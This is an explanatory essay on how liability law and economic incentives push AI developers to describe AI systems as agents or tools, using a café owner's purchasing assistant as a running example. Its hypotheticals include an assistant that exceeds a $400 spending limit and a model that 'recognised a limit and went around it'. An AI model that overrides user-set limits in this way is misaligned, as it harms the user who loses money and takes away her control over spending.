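# How liability law shapes developers' incentives to describe AI as agent or tool

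## What "agent" and "tool" mean in law, and who can be made to pay

Liability law settles who pays when one party's conduct or product harms another. Tort law covers civil wrongs such as careless driving, and its product liability branch covers defective goods. Agency law covers people who act for others, such as brokers and sales staff. Courts developed these rules for humans, companies and objects, and now have to apply them to AI agents. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps, taking actions such as sending messages or buying goods with little human direction.

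Agent framing presents an AI system as something that decides and acts itself, while tool framing presents it as an instrument whose results are attributed to whoever made or used it. "The assistant chose an expensive supplier" and "the company's software placed a faulty order" can report the same event, and the company that built the software has some freedom to choose between them. Which description lets the company pay less, and does the answer distort how it investigates and discloses misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against what the system's developer or user intended?

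### A purchase that goes wrong

Suppose Ana, a café owner, subscribes to an AI purchasing assistant and tells it to restock coffee beans for no more than $400. The assistant finds a bulk discount and orders $4,000 worth from a wholesaler that accepts no returns. Three parties might have to bear the extra $3,600: the developer, which trained the AI model inside the assistant; the deployer, a software firm that built the assistant around the model and sold it to Ana; and Ana herself, the user.

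Products already on sale come close to this. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a Washington Post journalist whose ChatGPT agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. In November 2026, OpenAI launched a wallet that lets its personal AI agents, called dots, pay with a user's card. Every purchase requires a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), so Ana would have had a chance to stop the order. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the company plans to gradually give the agents more control.

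### Three senses of one word

In computer science, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses "AI agent" in roughly this way, for systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. Ana's assistant is an agent in this sense, but that implies nothing about its legal position.

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often consult, defines agency as the relationship that arises when the principal agrees that the agent shall act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. An agent with authority can bind the principal to a contract. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes actual authority, which the principal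 confers on the agent, from ostensible authority, which arises when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority.

An agent's authority often extends beyond the literal instructions. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by 9 a.m. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although two other carriers charge $100 and $75. The assistant likely had implied authority to do so, because a reasonable person given the same instructions could believe the boss would agree. A human buyer whom Ana had told to stay under $400 could not reasonably believe she would agree to a $4,000 order. If Ana had presented the buyer to the wholesaler as her agent without mentioning the limit, she might still owe the wholesaler the money, but she could recover it from the buyer, who broke a duty to her.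 She could not recover it from software. Desai and Riedl point out that a program cannot consent to an agency relationship and does not fear the penalties that deter a human agent from misconduct.

The third sense comes from ethics. A moral agent is a being that can deserve blame, roughly because it can understand what it is doing and why that might be wrong. A human sales clerk is an agent in all three senses, which may be why English speakers rarely separate them. Philosophers dispute whether any AI system is a moral agent, but a court can decide who pays for the beans without settling that question.

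Arguments that switch between these senses can sound valid when they are not. A deployer could argue that the assistant was Ana's agent, that principals answer for their agents, and that Ana must therefore pay. The first premise is true in the computer-science sense of "agent" and the second in the legal sense, so the conclusion does not follow. A developer could argue that the assistant acted on its own and is therefore responsible for what it did, but acting on one's own creates responsibility only for beings that can bear blame. Someone could also argue that the assistant is a tool, that tools do what their users make them do, and that Ana therefore overspent. The second premise is true of a hammer but not of a system that picks the supplier and the quantity.

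The ambiguity can make scholars seem to disagree. Kolt writes that AI agents are "not mere tools, but actors". Desai and Riedl write that "they are tools" and call it a mistake to equate computer agents with human ones. Kolt is contrasting software that carries out a plan with software that only produces text, while Desai and Riedl are denying that software can be party to a legal relationship. Both claims can be true, and a lawyer could quote either sentence to a judge. Kolt also quotes the English judge Lord Herschell, who complained in 1897 that "no word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent.'"

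### Why the bill cannot go to the software

A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Humans and companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not. The Restatement's commentary, which Kolt quotes, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though he notes that the passage is qualified by "at present". In the US, Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have since ruled out AI personhood by statute, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI".

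So Ana cannot sue the assistant, and calling it an agent cannot by itself make it pay. A judgment against it would be worthless anyway, because it owns nothing. Even a ChatGPT Wallet holds only a token that stands in for the user's own card.

However, the label can weaken the case against one of the parties behind the software. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the resulting gap, in which nobody can sue the AI and its owner may escape liability by arguing that he did not directly control or foresee the decision. If that argument succeeds, Ana, or whoever else the assistant harmed, bears the loss.

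### Four routes to someone who can pay

**Contract.** A contract claim rests on what the parties promised each other. Ana probably has to pay the wholesaler, because US electronic-commerce statutes allow an "electronic agent", a program that acts without a human reviewing each action, to form binding contracts for its user. Whether she can recover the money from the deployer depends on the terms she accepted. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions dots take on their behalf, including purchases. The American retailer Target has a similar rule for its shopping assistant. Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026) reports that any order the assistant places counts as authorised by the customer, even if it is a mistake. "Authorised" is a term from agency law, but the effect is the same as if the customer had placed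 the order herself.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also cap the company's liability at $100 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is greater, and send most disputes to arbitration. If Ana's deployer had copied that cap and charged her $20 a month, she could recover at most $240 of her $3,600. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* warns that courts may refuse to enforce terms that put all responsibility on users. Such terms also do not bind a stranger who never accepted them.

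Ana would also have to prove what she asked for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that banks may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) writes that "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." Ana gave the assistant a means of payment, but she did not ask it to weigh a bulk discount against her limit.

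**Negligence** is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The injured party has to prove that the other party was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) describes the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge, under which it is careless to leave out a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm without it. Suppose the deployer handles a million orders a year, one in 10,000 overspends by $3,600, and a hard spending limit would have cost $20,000 a year. Without the limit, the expected loss is $360,000 a year (100 orders at $3,600 each), so the deployer should have added it.

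Negligence also requires that a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen this kind of harm, if not its exact course. Describing the AI as an agent appeals to defendants because it lets them present the order as a surprise that nobody could have predicted. Much depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. Perhaps nobody foresaw an order for $4,000 worth of beans, but overspending by a purchasing assistant is easy to foresee. Tech Newsday reports that Target declines to guarantee that its assistant "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances". That disclaimer protects Target in contract, but it could help a plaintiff in negligence show that the harm was foreseeable. Kolt questions whether a foreseeability requirement suits software whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

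A defendant may also argue that there was a superseding cause, a later event that courts treat as relieving an earlier wrongdoer of liability. If the deployer had switched off a spending limit that the developer supplied, the developer could cite that decision. A bolder defendant could cite the assistant's own choice, though California's AB 316 bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

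Under **strict product liability**, the makers and sellers of defective products can be liable for harm without proof of carelessness. Lawyers distinguish manufacturing defects, which affect individual units, from design defects, which lie in the product's design. Makers must also warn of risks. Herbosch observes that harmful AI output usually stems from training, so it tends to count as a design defect. A court will then generally ask whether the developer could reasonably have made the product safer. This is close to a negligence inquiry, so the liability is much less strict.

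Most US courts also do not let a buyer like Ana use product liability, and often not negligence either, to recover purely financial loss from a product that disappointed her. She can rely only on her contract. If the assistant instead ordered the wrong cleaning chemical and the fumes injured Ana's barista, the barista, who never agreed to the $240 cap, could sue both the developer and the deployer in tort.

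**Vicarious liability** is one party's liability for another's wrong, as when an employer pays for a crash that an employee caused while making deliveries. The employer need not have been careless. But the doctrine requires a wrongdoer, and software without legal personhood fits that role poorly. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes how hard it would be to hold a company's human founder vicariously liable for autonomous AI agents. A court willing to treat an AI agent as analogous to an employee would still have to decide who the employer is, since, as *AI Agents are not ready* points out, trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an agent does.

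The analogy could also reward companies for exercising little control over their AI. A business is not vicariously liable for an independent contractor, and courts tell contractors from employees partly by how much control the business exercised (Gabison and Xian, 2025, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*). Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, who warns that operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. A related rule avoids this problem by making a principal liable for carelessly selecting or supervising an agent. The barista could bring a comparable claim against the deployer, or against Ana, without having to establish what the assistant is.

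### What the description can still change

A human or a company always pays, but how the AI is described can affect which one pays, under which rule, and what the claimant must prove. AI companies generally describe their chatbots as services, platforms or tools, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, still in committee in mid-November 2026, would instead class chatbots as consumer products, so a provider could be liable even after taking all reasonable care.

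A company can sell a tool as a product or offer it as a service, so calling an AI system a tool does not determine which liability rules apply. Gabison and Xian argue that AI agents become more like services as they become more autonomous, and for services courts usually ask whether the provider took reasonable care. Describing an assistant as an agent might therefore help its developer by replacing strict liability with negligence, but it might also hurt the developer by encouraging a court to treat the assistant like an employee. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would remove most of this flexibility by classifying the most advanced AI models as products and ruling out the defence that a model acted on its own.

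Much of the evidence is in the developer's files. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents, the barista's lawyer would ask for test results and internal messages. A six-month-old report that the model sometimes ordered hazardous goods nobody had asked for would be strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable. A developer that never ran the test would have no such report, but a court may find the failure to test careless in itself. A jury may also react very differently to "the model decided the restriction did not apply" than to "we did not enforce the restriction", even though both could describe the same fault.

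Developers also describe their products to people outside the courtroom. Buyers want to know how much work a product will do for them, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises "proactive personal assistants that can take on ongoing responsibilities". Users accept terms that make them responsible for what those assistants do. Regulators need to know who controls the system. Investors weigh what it could earn against what lawsuits could cost, and researchers want an accurate account of what it did and why. In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyer can show the court what a developer told any of these audiences.

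## What economic theory predicts about describing and investigating AI

A developer that expects its files and advertising to end up in court has to decide how hard to look for faults in its AI systems and how to describe what those systems do. Economists usually model such choices by assuming that a company picks the option with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability. Real companies are less calculating, so these models predict the direction of a legal rule's effect better than its size.

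### When it pays to test

Suppose the developer of Ana's purchasing assistant can run a $1 million test for a fault that makes the assistant order hazardous goods. There is a 10% chance that the fault exists. If it does and nobody fixes it, it will cause $50 million of harm. Engineers can fix it for $3 million, but only after they find it.

Under strict liability, not testing has an expected cost of $5 million (a 10% chance of $50 million in liability). Testing has an expected cost of $1.3 million ($1 million for the test plus a 10% chance of the $3 million repair), so the developer tests. Shavell (1992) reached the same result in general form in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. A company that pays for all the harm it causes has reason to investigate exactly as much as is best for society, because it saves the full value of any harm it prevents.

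Under negligence, the result depends on what the court counts as careless. If the court holds the developer liable only for faults it knew about, the developer avoids liability by not testing, while testing still costs $1.3 million. The developer therefore does not test, and the victims bear the expected $5 million. Shavell found that a negligence rule works well if it requires companies to investigate properly, or judges their precautions as though they had. Other versions can lead to too little investigation or too much. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) cites an argument by Louis Kaplow and Shavell that companies may investigate too much because a company that learns its product is fairly safe can cut back on precautions and still escape liability, while the victims bear the extra accidents.

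Now suppose the court punishes a failure to test with probability q. Not testing then has an expected cost of 5q million dollars, so the $1.3 million test is worth buying only if q exceeds 26%. A judge who applied the Learned Hand test would always find the failure negligent, since $1.3 million of precaution avoids $5 million of harm. But q also depends on whether victims sue. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell argues that liability deters too little mainly because victims may not sue and the company may be unable to pay. If victims sue over only a fifth of the harm, q is at most 20% and the developer skips the test.

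The choice of description also affects q. Agent framing lowers it if a lawyer persuades judges that nobody could have foreseen an autonomous system's choice. Tool framing can have a similar effect by shifting part of the liability to the user. A developer that expects to pay for a fifth of the harm has $1 million at stake and will not spend $1.3 million on testing to avoid it. In this example, the developer tests only if it expects to pay for more than 26% of the harm, whatever the reason it escapes the rest. A description that reduces the developer's liability therefore also reduces its incentive to investigate, even if nobody at the company chose it for that purpose.

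### When the findings become evidence

The example so far has favored testing by assuming that the repair removes all the harm. Suppose instead that the repair leaves $5 million of harm, and that the record of the finding multiplies the damages for that harm by m. Jurors who read that the company knew of the fault and only partly fixed it might well add punitive damages, which punish the defendant, to the victim's compensation. Testing now costs 1 + 10% × (3 + 5m), or 1.3 + 0.5m million dollars.

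Under strict liability, where not testing costs $5 million, testing still pays while m is below 7.4. The incentive to test is less robust under negligence. If the court makes the developer pay for the remaining harm because the developer knew of the fault, testing pays only when q exceeds 0.26 + 0.1m. Courts must then punish more than 36% of failures to test when m is 1, and more than 56% when m is 3.

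A damages multiplier discourages testing when it applies only to companies with records. If courts instead tripled the damages for this kind of harm whether or not the developer had tested, not testing would cost $15 million and testing $2.8 million, so the developer would still save money by testing.

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that American courts had given chemical manufacturers "immunity for ignorance" and a "penalty for knowledge". The immunity comes from the rules on causation. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure must produce scientific research showing that the chemical can cause it, and often only the manufacturer can do that research. The penalty arises because a manufacturer that does the research voluntarily may give victims the evidence they lack. Some courts excuse a manufacturer that did state-of-the-art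 testing, but manufacturers cannot rely on this, because victims' lawyers often choose where to sue and a jury may decide that a good testing programme fell slightly short.

Wagner also criticises Shavell's 1992 result, writing that strict liability makes companies investigate only if victims have some other source of information. Even under strict liability, victims must prove that the product hurt them. In the example, if they can trace only 20% of the harm without the developer's data, not testing costs the developer $1 million and it chooses not to test.

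Wagner's evidence was that more than 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. That fits her theory, but it would also fit a simpler one in which research is expensive and customers do not pay extra for it. She blames markets and regulators as well as courts.

Her argument applies to some AI harms much better than to others. She exempts injuries that appear straight after exposure, because their cause is easier to establish. If the assistant orders the wrong cleaning chemical and the barista collapses, the order log and the invoice show what happened. But if the assistant slightly favours expensive suppliers across 100,000 customers, Ana could not detect this from her own orders, and perhaps only the developer could. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) proposes liability rules that would make companies investigate what they have deliberately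 left unknown. In the example, this means raising q.

### What buyers learn from silence

Some harm falls on customers, who can refuse to buy a product they think is risky. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) ask whether the law should force companies to tell customers what their tests found. In their model, each company can pay to learn how much harm its product will do on average. Customers know the range of possible harm, but they cannot tell whether a silent company has tested.

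Suppose half of all shopping assistants will cost their users $2 a month in bad orders and the other half $10, an average of $6. Half the developers test their products. If disclosure is voluntary, those that find $2 publish the result and those that find $10 keep quiet. The undisclosed products are then all the untested ones and the bad tested ones, and they cost users about $7.33 on average. A developer that tests has an even chance of lowering its customers' estimate from $7.33 to $2. If the result is bad, it stays silent and the estimate remains $7.33.

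If disclosure is mandatory, silence means that the company has not tested, so customers assume $6. A test moves the estimate to $2 or $10 with equal probability. On average the developer gains only the ability to set a better price, so fewer developers will test. Polinsky and Shavell prove that society may do better either with more testing and some concealment or with less testing and full disclosure. They found no simple condition that determines which is better.

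The results under negligence are the same as with no liability, because companies take the required care and then owe nothing. Under strict liability, customers who know they will be fully compensated stop caring about the risk, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. If customers can also take precautions, and lose their compensation when they fail to, the company has a reason to publish even bad news. A developer that had to repay Ana's losses would want to tell her that the assistant sometimes overspends, so that she would set a limit on her card.

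Ana's contract, however, limits the amount she can recover to $240, so she is not in that position. The version of the model without liability fits customers like her more closely, and in that version developers disclose bad results only if the law requires it.

### Describing one product in two ways

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies either publish a number or stay silent. Developers can also choose how to describe their AI, and a simple model shows when they benefit from describing it differently to different people.

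Advertising an assistant as an agent attracts buyers who want to delegate work. It also leads them to expect the assistant to stay within a spending limit without supervision, so more of them make claims when it overspends. If this advertising adds $4 million in profit before claims and $1.5 million in claims, the developer gains $2.5 million. Describing the assistant as a tool in the user terms and in court presents checking the order as the user's job. If expected harm is $5 million and this description shifts 60% of it to users, the developer saves $3 million.

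A developer that uses agent framing everywhere gains $2.5 million, and one that uses tool framing everywhere gains $3 million. A developer that calls its product an agent when selling it and a tool when defending against liability claims collects both gains, $5.5 million, if nobody compares the two descriptions. Tesla's marketing of its driver-assistance software is a familiar example of the tension between them.

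Let e be the probability that a court sees both the advertisement and the terms. If it does, the developer loses the $3 million saving and pays, say, another $2 million for misleading its customers.

| What the developer does | e = 0 | e = 50% | e = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framing everywhere | $2.5m | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| Tool framing everywhere | $3m | $3m | $3m |
| Agent framing for buyers, tool framing for users and courts | $5.5m | $3m | $0.5m |

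A developer that uses both descriptions earns N + T − e(T + P), where N is the net gain in sales from agent framing, T is the saving from tool framing, P is the penalty for inconsistency, and e is the chance that the court sees the advertisement. This beats the better of the two consistent policies only when e(T + P) is smaller than both N and T. Here, that requires e to be below 50%. If the court always sees the advertisement, using both descriptions is never more profitable than being consistent, even with no penalty, because the developer loses the whole saving from tool framing.

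If a court admits the advertisement as evidence, developers will describe their products consistently, but not necessarily accurately. With these numbers, a developer that has to pick one description picks tool framing, even for an assistant that chooses the supplier and the quantity by itself. A law such as California's AB 316 removes the gain from agent framing in court, but not this gain from tool framing.

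The same pressure discourages candid statements more than it discourages advertising. Suppose a developer that uses tool framing everywhere is considering a research report saying that its assistant "chose to ignore" a spending limit. The report would bring perhaps $500,000 in goodwill and easier recruitment, but would cost $5 million if a victim's lawyer used it. Publishing is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below 10%, whereas the advertisement was worth running up to 50%. A rule that made every statement equally usable in court would therefore deter candid research reports well before it deterred advertising.

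### Harms too large to pay for

A company cannot lose more than it has. In the testing example, a developer with $10 million would go bankrupt before paying the full $50 million, so its expected loss from not testing is only $1 million. A developer will test only if it has more than $13 million. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how parties behave when their assets are smaller than the harm they might do. A small firm that builds a purchasing assistant on someone else's model could easily be in this position, but the largest developers are not unless the harm is enormous.

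The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could pay compensation for them. In an essay for Noema, he imagines a system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the disaster is even worse.

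Suppose a developer worth $10 billion releases a system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected liability is only $1 million, because it can pay at most $10 billion. A $5 million precaution that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $50 million but the developer's expected liability by only $500,000, so the developer would not buy it.

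Weil proposes collecting the missing money earlier, through strict liability and punitive damages in "near miss" cases, where a system causes a related harm small enough for the developer to pay for. Suppose the fault behind the catastrophe also has a 10% chance of causing a minor incident first. Punitive damages of $990 million for that incident would add the missing $99 million to the developer's expected costs. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current US law does not allow this because it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages.

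In the same post, Weil concedes that a developer could spend its money on preventing the minor incidents while leaving the catastrophic risk almost untouched. He would therefore base the damages heavily on how strongly the two risks are correlated, so that a developer pays most for incidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. A court would have to estimate both that correlation and the 1-in-10,000 chance for an event that has never happened. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also accepts that his approach works poorly for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning.

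Weil's proposal would also change how developers want to describe an incident. An overspend caused by a faulty setting costs $3,600, whereas an overspend by a model that recognised a limit and went around it might count as a near miss and lead to damages of hundreds of millions. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to describe the model as a tool in the incident report. Weil's damages are based on the harm, and damages of that kind did not discourage testing in the testing example. But the developer's own research would often be the best evidence that an incident was a near miss, and to that extent the developer would again be penalised for what it knows.

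Weil (2024) argues for relying mainly on tort law in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung expect less from tort law and would use it mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Shavell's model of liability and regulation supports neither side completely. In the model, using both is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators know too little about the risks and courts cannot collect from companies that nobody sues or that have no money.

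### Insurance

Compulsory insurance can cover damages that a bankrupt developer could not pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that it helps if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but can make matters worse if they cannot. In the testing example, an insurer that can check the test results would charge a developer about $5 million without the test and almost nothing with it, so the developer would test. An insurer that cannot check would charge the same either way, so testing would save the developer nothing. Weil's more recent framework, summarised in a Harvard College (2026) talk announcement, includes insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. These requirements would work only if insurers could measure the capabilities, and they would give developers a reason not to find new ones.

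Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company may refuse even free information about whether its product is dangerous. A company that doesn't know can insure at an average price. If it finds out, it may learn that it has to pay a higher price, and it can no longer insure against that discovery. This result depends on the company being risk-averse, so it probably fits a start-up whose founders have all their wealth in one product better than a large company with many shareholders.

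Insurance exclusions also affect how developers describe and investigate AI. If an insurer excludes all harm by AI systems, a rich developer must pay for the harm from its own funds and so has a strong reason to test, while a developer too poor to pay damages is again judgment proof and has less reason to. A narrower exclusion for "autonomous decisions" would encourage policyholders to describe their software as a tool, and an exclusion for faults the developer already knew about would discourage it from looking for them.

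### Reputation and staff

Customers can punish a company even when no court would. Under the rule that punishes only known faults, the developer still tests if it expects a harmful incident to cost it more than $13 million in lost business, since 10% of that is the $1.3 million cost of testing. A company with many millions of subscribers could easily lose that much. But customers will leave only if they hear about the incident and blame the developer, so the developer can keep their business by convincing them that the user was careless.

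Choosing not to test also works only if the company remains unaware of the fault. Engineers notice odd behaviour without running a formal test, and some of them will tell others about it. If there is a 26% chance that someone inside the company would notice the fault and later testify about it, not testing costs as much as testing. If that testimony would triple the damages, the costs are equal at a chance of about 9%.

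Employees' willingness to disclose faults does not always encourage companies to investigate, though. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies test more when they can hide a bad result, which they cannot do if an employee would publish it. Employees who would speak out therefore make it risky for a company to remain ignorant of faults its engineers are likely to notice anyway, but they also give managers a reason not to commission an expensive test when only that test would reveal the fault.

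## How negligence and product liability law treat claims of autonomy

In the economic models, liability was a single figure, the share of the harm a developer expects to pay for. A court reaches that share by answering several questions, and the defense that "the AI did it" affects each one differently. Suppose again that Ana's assistant orders the wrong cleaning chemical and the fumes injure her barista. To win a negligence claim, the barista must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused her injury. In a product liability claim, she must prove a defect instead of a breach. The developer can then argue that somebody else was at fault.

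### Duty and breach

Anyone who creates a risk of physical harm generally owes reasonable care to the people it might hurt, but nobody has a general duty to control other people. A developer that describes its AI as an agent can present itself as a bystander that failed to restrain someone else, but this argument is weak because the developer trained the model and put it on the market, and the law does not treat software as a person. Even if a court accepted the comparison, it would not help the developer much, because parents who know that their child is violent must take reasonable care to control the child, and a developer can likewise control its model by retraining it or switching it off.

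Tool framing is more useful to a developer that sells a general-purpose model to other companies. US courts generally do not hold the maker of a sound component liable for what another company builds with it. A developer that describes its model as a component, like an electric motor, can argue that liability falls on the deployer that turned it into, for example, a purchasing assistant. The developer loses this protection if the model is defective or if its engineers took a substantial part in building the assistant.

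Breach depends on what a reasonable developer would have done, and autonomy usually counts against the developer because a machine that acts unsupervised needs more safeguards than one that waits for someone to press a button. The argument that the harm was unforeseeable is weak for a developer that knows its model behaves unpredictably, because that knowledge is already a reason to restrict what the model can do. The argument is strongest when the kind of harm is new, and it gets weaker with every published incident.

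Sometimes the barista cannot find out why the assistant chose that chemical. Under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer carelessness from the accident alone if such accidents rarely happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. Tool framing can hurt a developer that runs the assistant on its own servers, because it suggests that the developer controlled it. Agent framing supports the developer's reply that even a carefully built assistant sometimes goes wrong.

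Tort law also has long experience with animals, which act by themselves and own nothing. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter urging California's governor to sign AB 316, compares AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the dog. The comparison could expose developers to more liability than the letter suggests. Under the traditional common-law rule, an owner who knows or has reason to know that an animal is unusually dangerous for its species is strictly liable for the resulting harm. If courts extended that rule to AI, a developer whose tests had shown that its system tended to order hazardous goods would be like the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone. A developer that had never tested its system would have a better chance of escaping strict liability.

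### Product and defect

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines a product in section 19 as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way, but services do not. An assistant that runs on a distant server is not tangible, so the barista has to argue that it is distributed and used like tangible property. Her argument is stronger because the developer sells the same software to everyone, but weaker if the assistant looks like a hired buyer who does a different job for each client. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that the court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a chatbot case, let a product liability claim proceed because the claim concerned the app's design rather than the ideas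 the app expressed.

Under section 2 of the same Restatement, a manufacturing defect exists when a product departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. This rule is stricter than those for design and warnings, and describing AI as an agent can expose a developer to it. A developer that insists "the model did something we never intended" comes close to admitting such a departure. Its best answer is that every customer received the same model, so no copy departed from the design. That answer makes it a design-defect case, as Herbosch expects most AI claims to become anyway.

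Under the Restatement's test for design defects, usually called the risk-utility test, the barista must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Suppose customers place a million orders a year, 5,000 of them for hazardous chemicals, and confirming an order takes 20 cents' worth of a customer's time. Confirming every order would cost $200,000 a year, while confirming only the hazardous ones would cost $1,000. If either version prevents one $50,000 injury every ten years, it saves $5,000 a year, so only the narrower version is worth adding. A developer that describes its product as an agent has a good argument against confirming every order, since people buy an assistant so that they do not have to approve everything, but that argument does not justify leaving out confirmation for hazardous orders.

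Some states also use a consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Advertising strongly affects those expectations. Customers who buy an assistant that "takes care of purchasing" expect it not to order poison, whereas buyers of an ordering tool expect to check the basket themselves. California uses both this test and a risk-benefit test. Under the latter, its Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court reserved the expectations test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Many buyers may not yet have enough experience with AI agents to do so.

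The duty to warn covers foreseeable risks that users would not notice. Describing the AI as a tool helps the developer argue that the risk was obvious, because everyone knows to read an order before sending it. That argument fails if the developer told customers they could stop reading orders. A general warning that AI makes mistakes may not be enough if the developer knew that its model confused two particular chemicals. A developer therefore has to disclose more when it knows more, but one that did not look for risks is still liable for failing to warn of those it should have discovered.

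### Causation and other people's fault

A later event usually does not count as a superseding cause if the risk of that event is what made the earlier conduct careless. If omitting the confirmation step was careless because the assistant might order something dangerous, the developer cannot excuse the omission by pointing to a dangerous order. The developer has a better argument when the harm differs from the risk that made its conduct careless. If its only mistake was to leave out a spending limit, and the harmful chemical cost $12, a limit would not have protected the barista.

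A human's act is much more likely than software's to count as a superseding cause, especially if it is deliberate and unpredictable. This favours describing AI as a tool, which directs attention to the person using it. In testimony to US senators, the Institute for Law & AI warned that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. Ordinary misuse gives the developer a weaker defence. If many customers predictably approve orders without reading them, a court can expect the developer to design for that behaviour.

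Even when the user's conduct does not break the chain of causation, it can reduce what the developer owes. Under comparative fault, a jury divides responsibility by percentage. Suppose the barista's damages are $500,000, in a state where each party pays only its own share. A developer that is 60% at fault owes $300,000. If the developer persuades the jury that the assistant was a tool other people should have supervised, and the developer's share falls to 20%, it owes $100,000.

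Under current law, courts divide fault among people and organisations, so a jury cannot assign a share of the fault to the assistant. If it could, agent framing would help defendants even more. A 40% share for the assistant would leave the barista $200,000 short, because the assistant has no money.

Developers benefit more from tool framing on most of these questions. Agent framing is most useful to them for arguing that the system is a service and that more supervision would defeat its purpose.

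| Question | Effect of agent framing on the developer's case | Effect of tool framing on the developer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Little gain, since the developer created the risk | Helps a developer that supplied only a component |
| Breach | Usually hurts, since independence calls for more safeguards; helps if the kind of harm was new | Helps if a reasonable user would have checked |
| Is it a product? | May help, by making the system look like a service | May hurt, by inviting strict liability |
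| Manufacturing defect | Hurts if it suggests a departure from the design | Little effect |
| Design: risk-utility | Helps against broad approval requirements | Hurts, since a tool loses little by waiting for approval |
| Design: consumer expectations | Hurts, since buyers expect to delegate safely | Helps, since buyers expect to supervise |
| Failure to warn | Hurts, since users who delegate may miss the risk | Helps if the risk was obvious |
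| Superseding cause | Rarely helps | Helps if a person intervened unforeseeably |
| Comparative fault | No gain, since software cannot take a share | Helps move a share to the user or deployer |

### What California's AB 316 bars

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code and took effect in January 2026. When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, "it shall not be a defense, and the defendant may not assert," that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it binds the developer, the deployer and Ana.

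The next subdivision preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", along with evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". The drafting is slightly odd, because causation and foreseeability are usually part of what the plaintiff must prove, while an affirmative defence normally defeats a claim even if she proves all of it. But the legislature clearly meant to let defendants keep contesting both.

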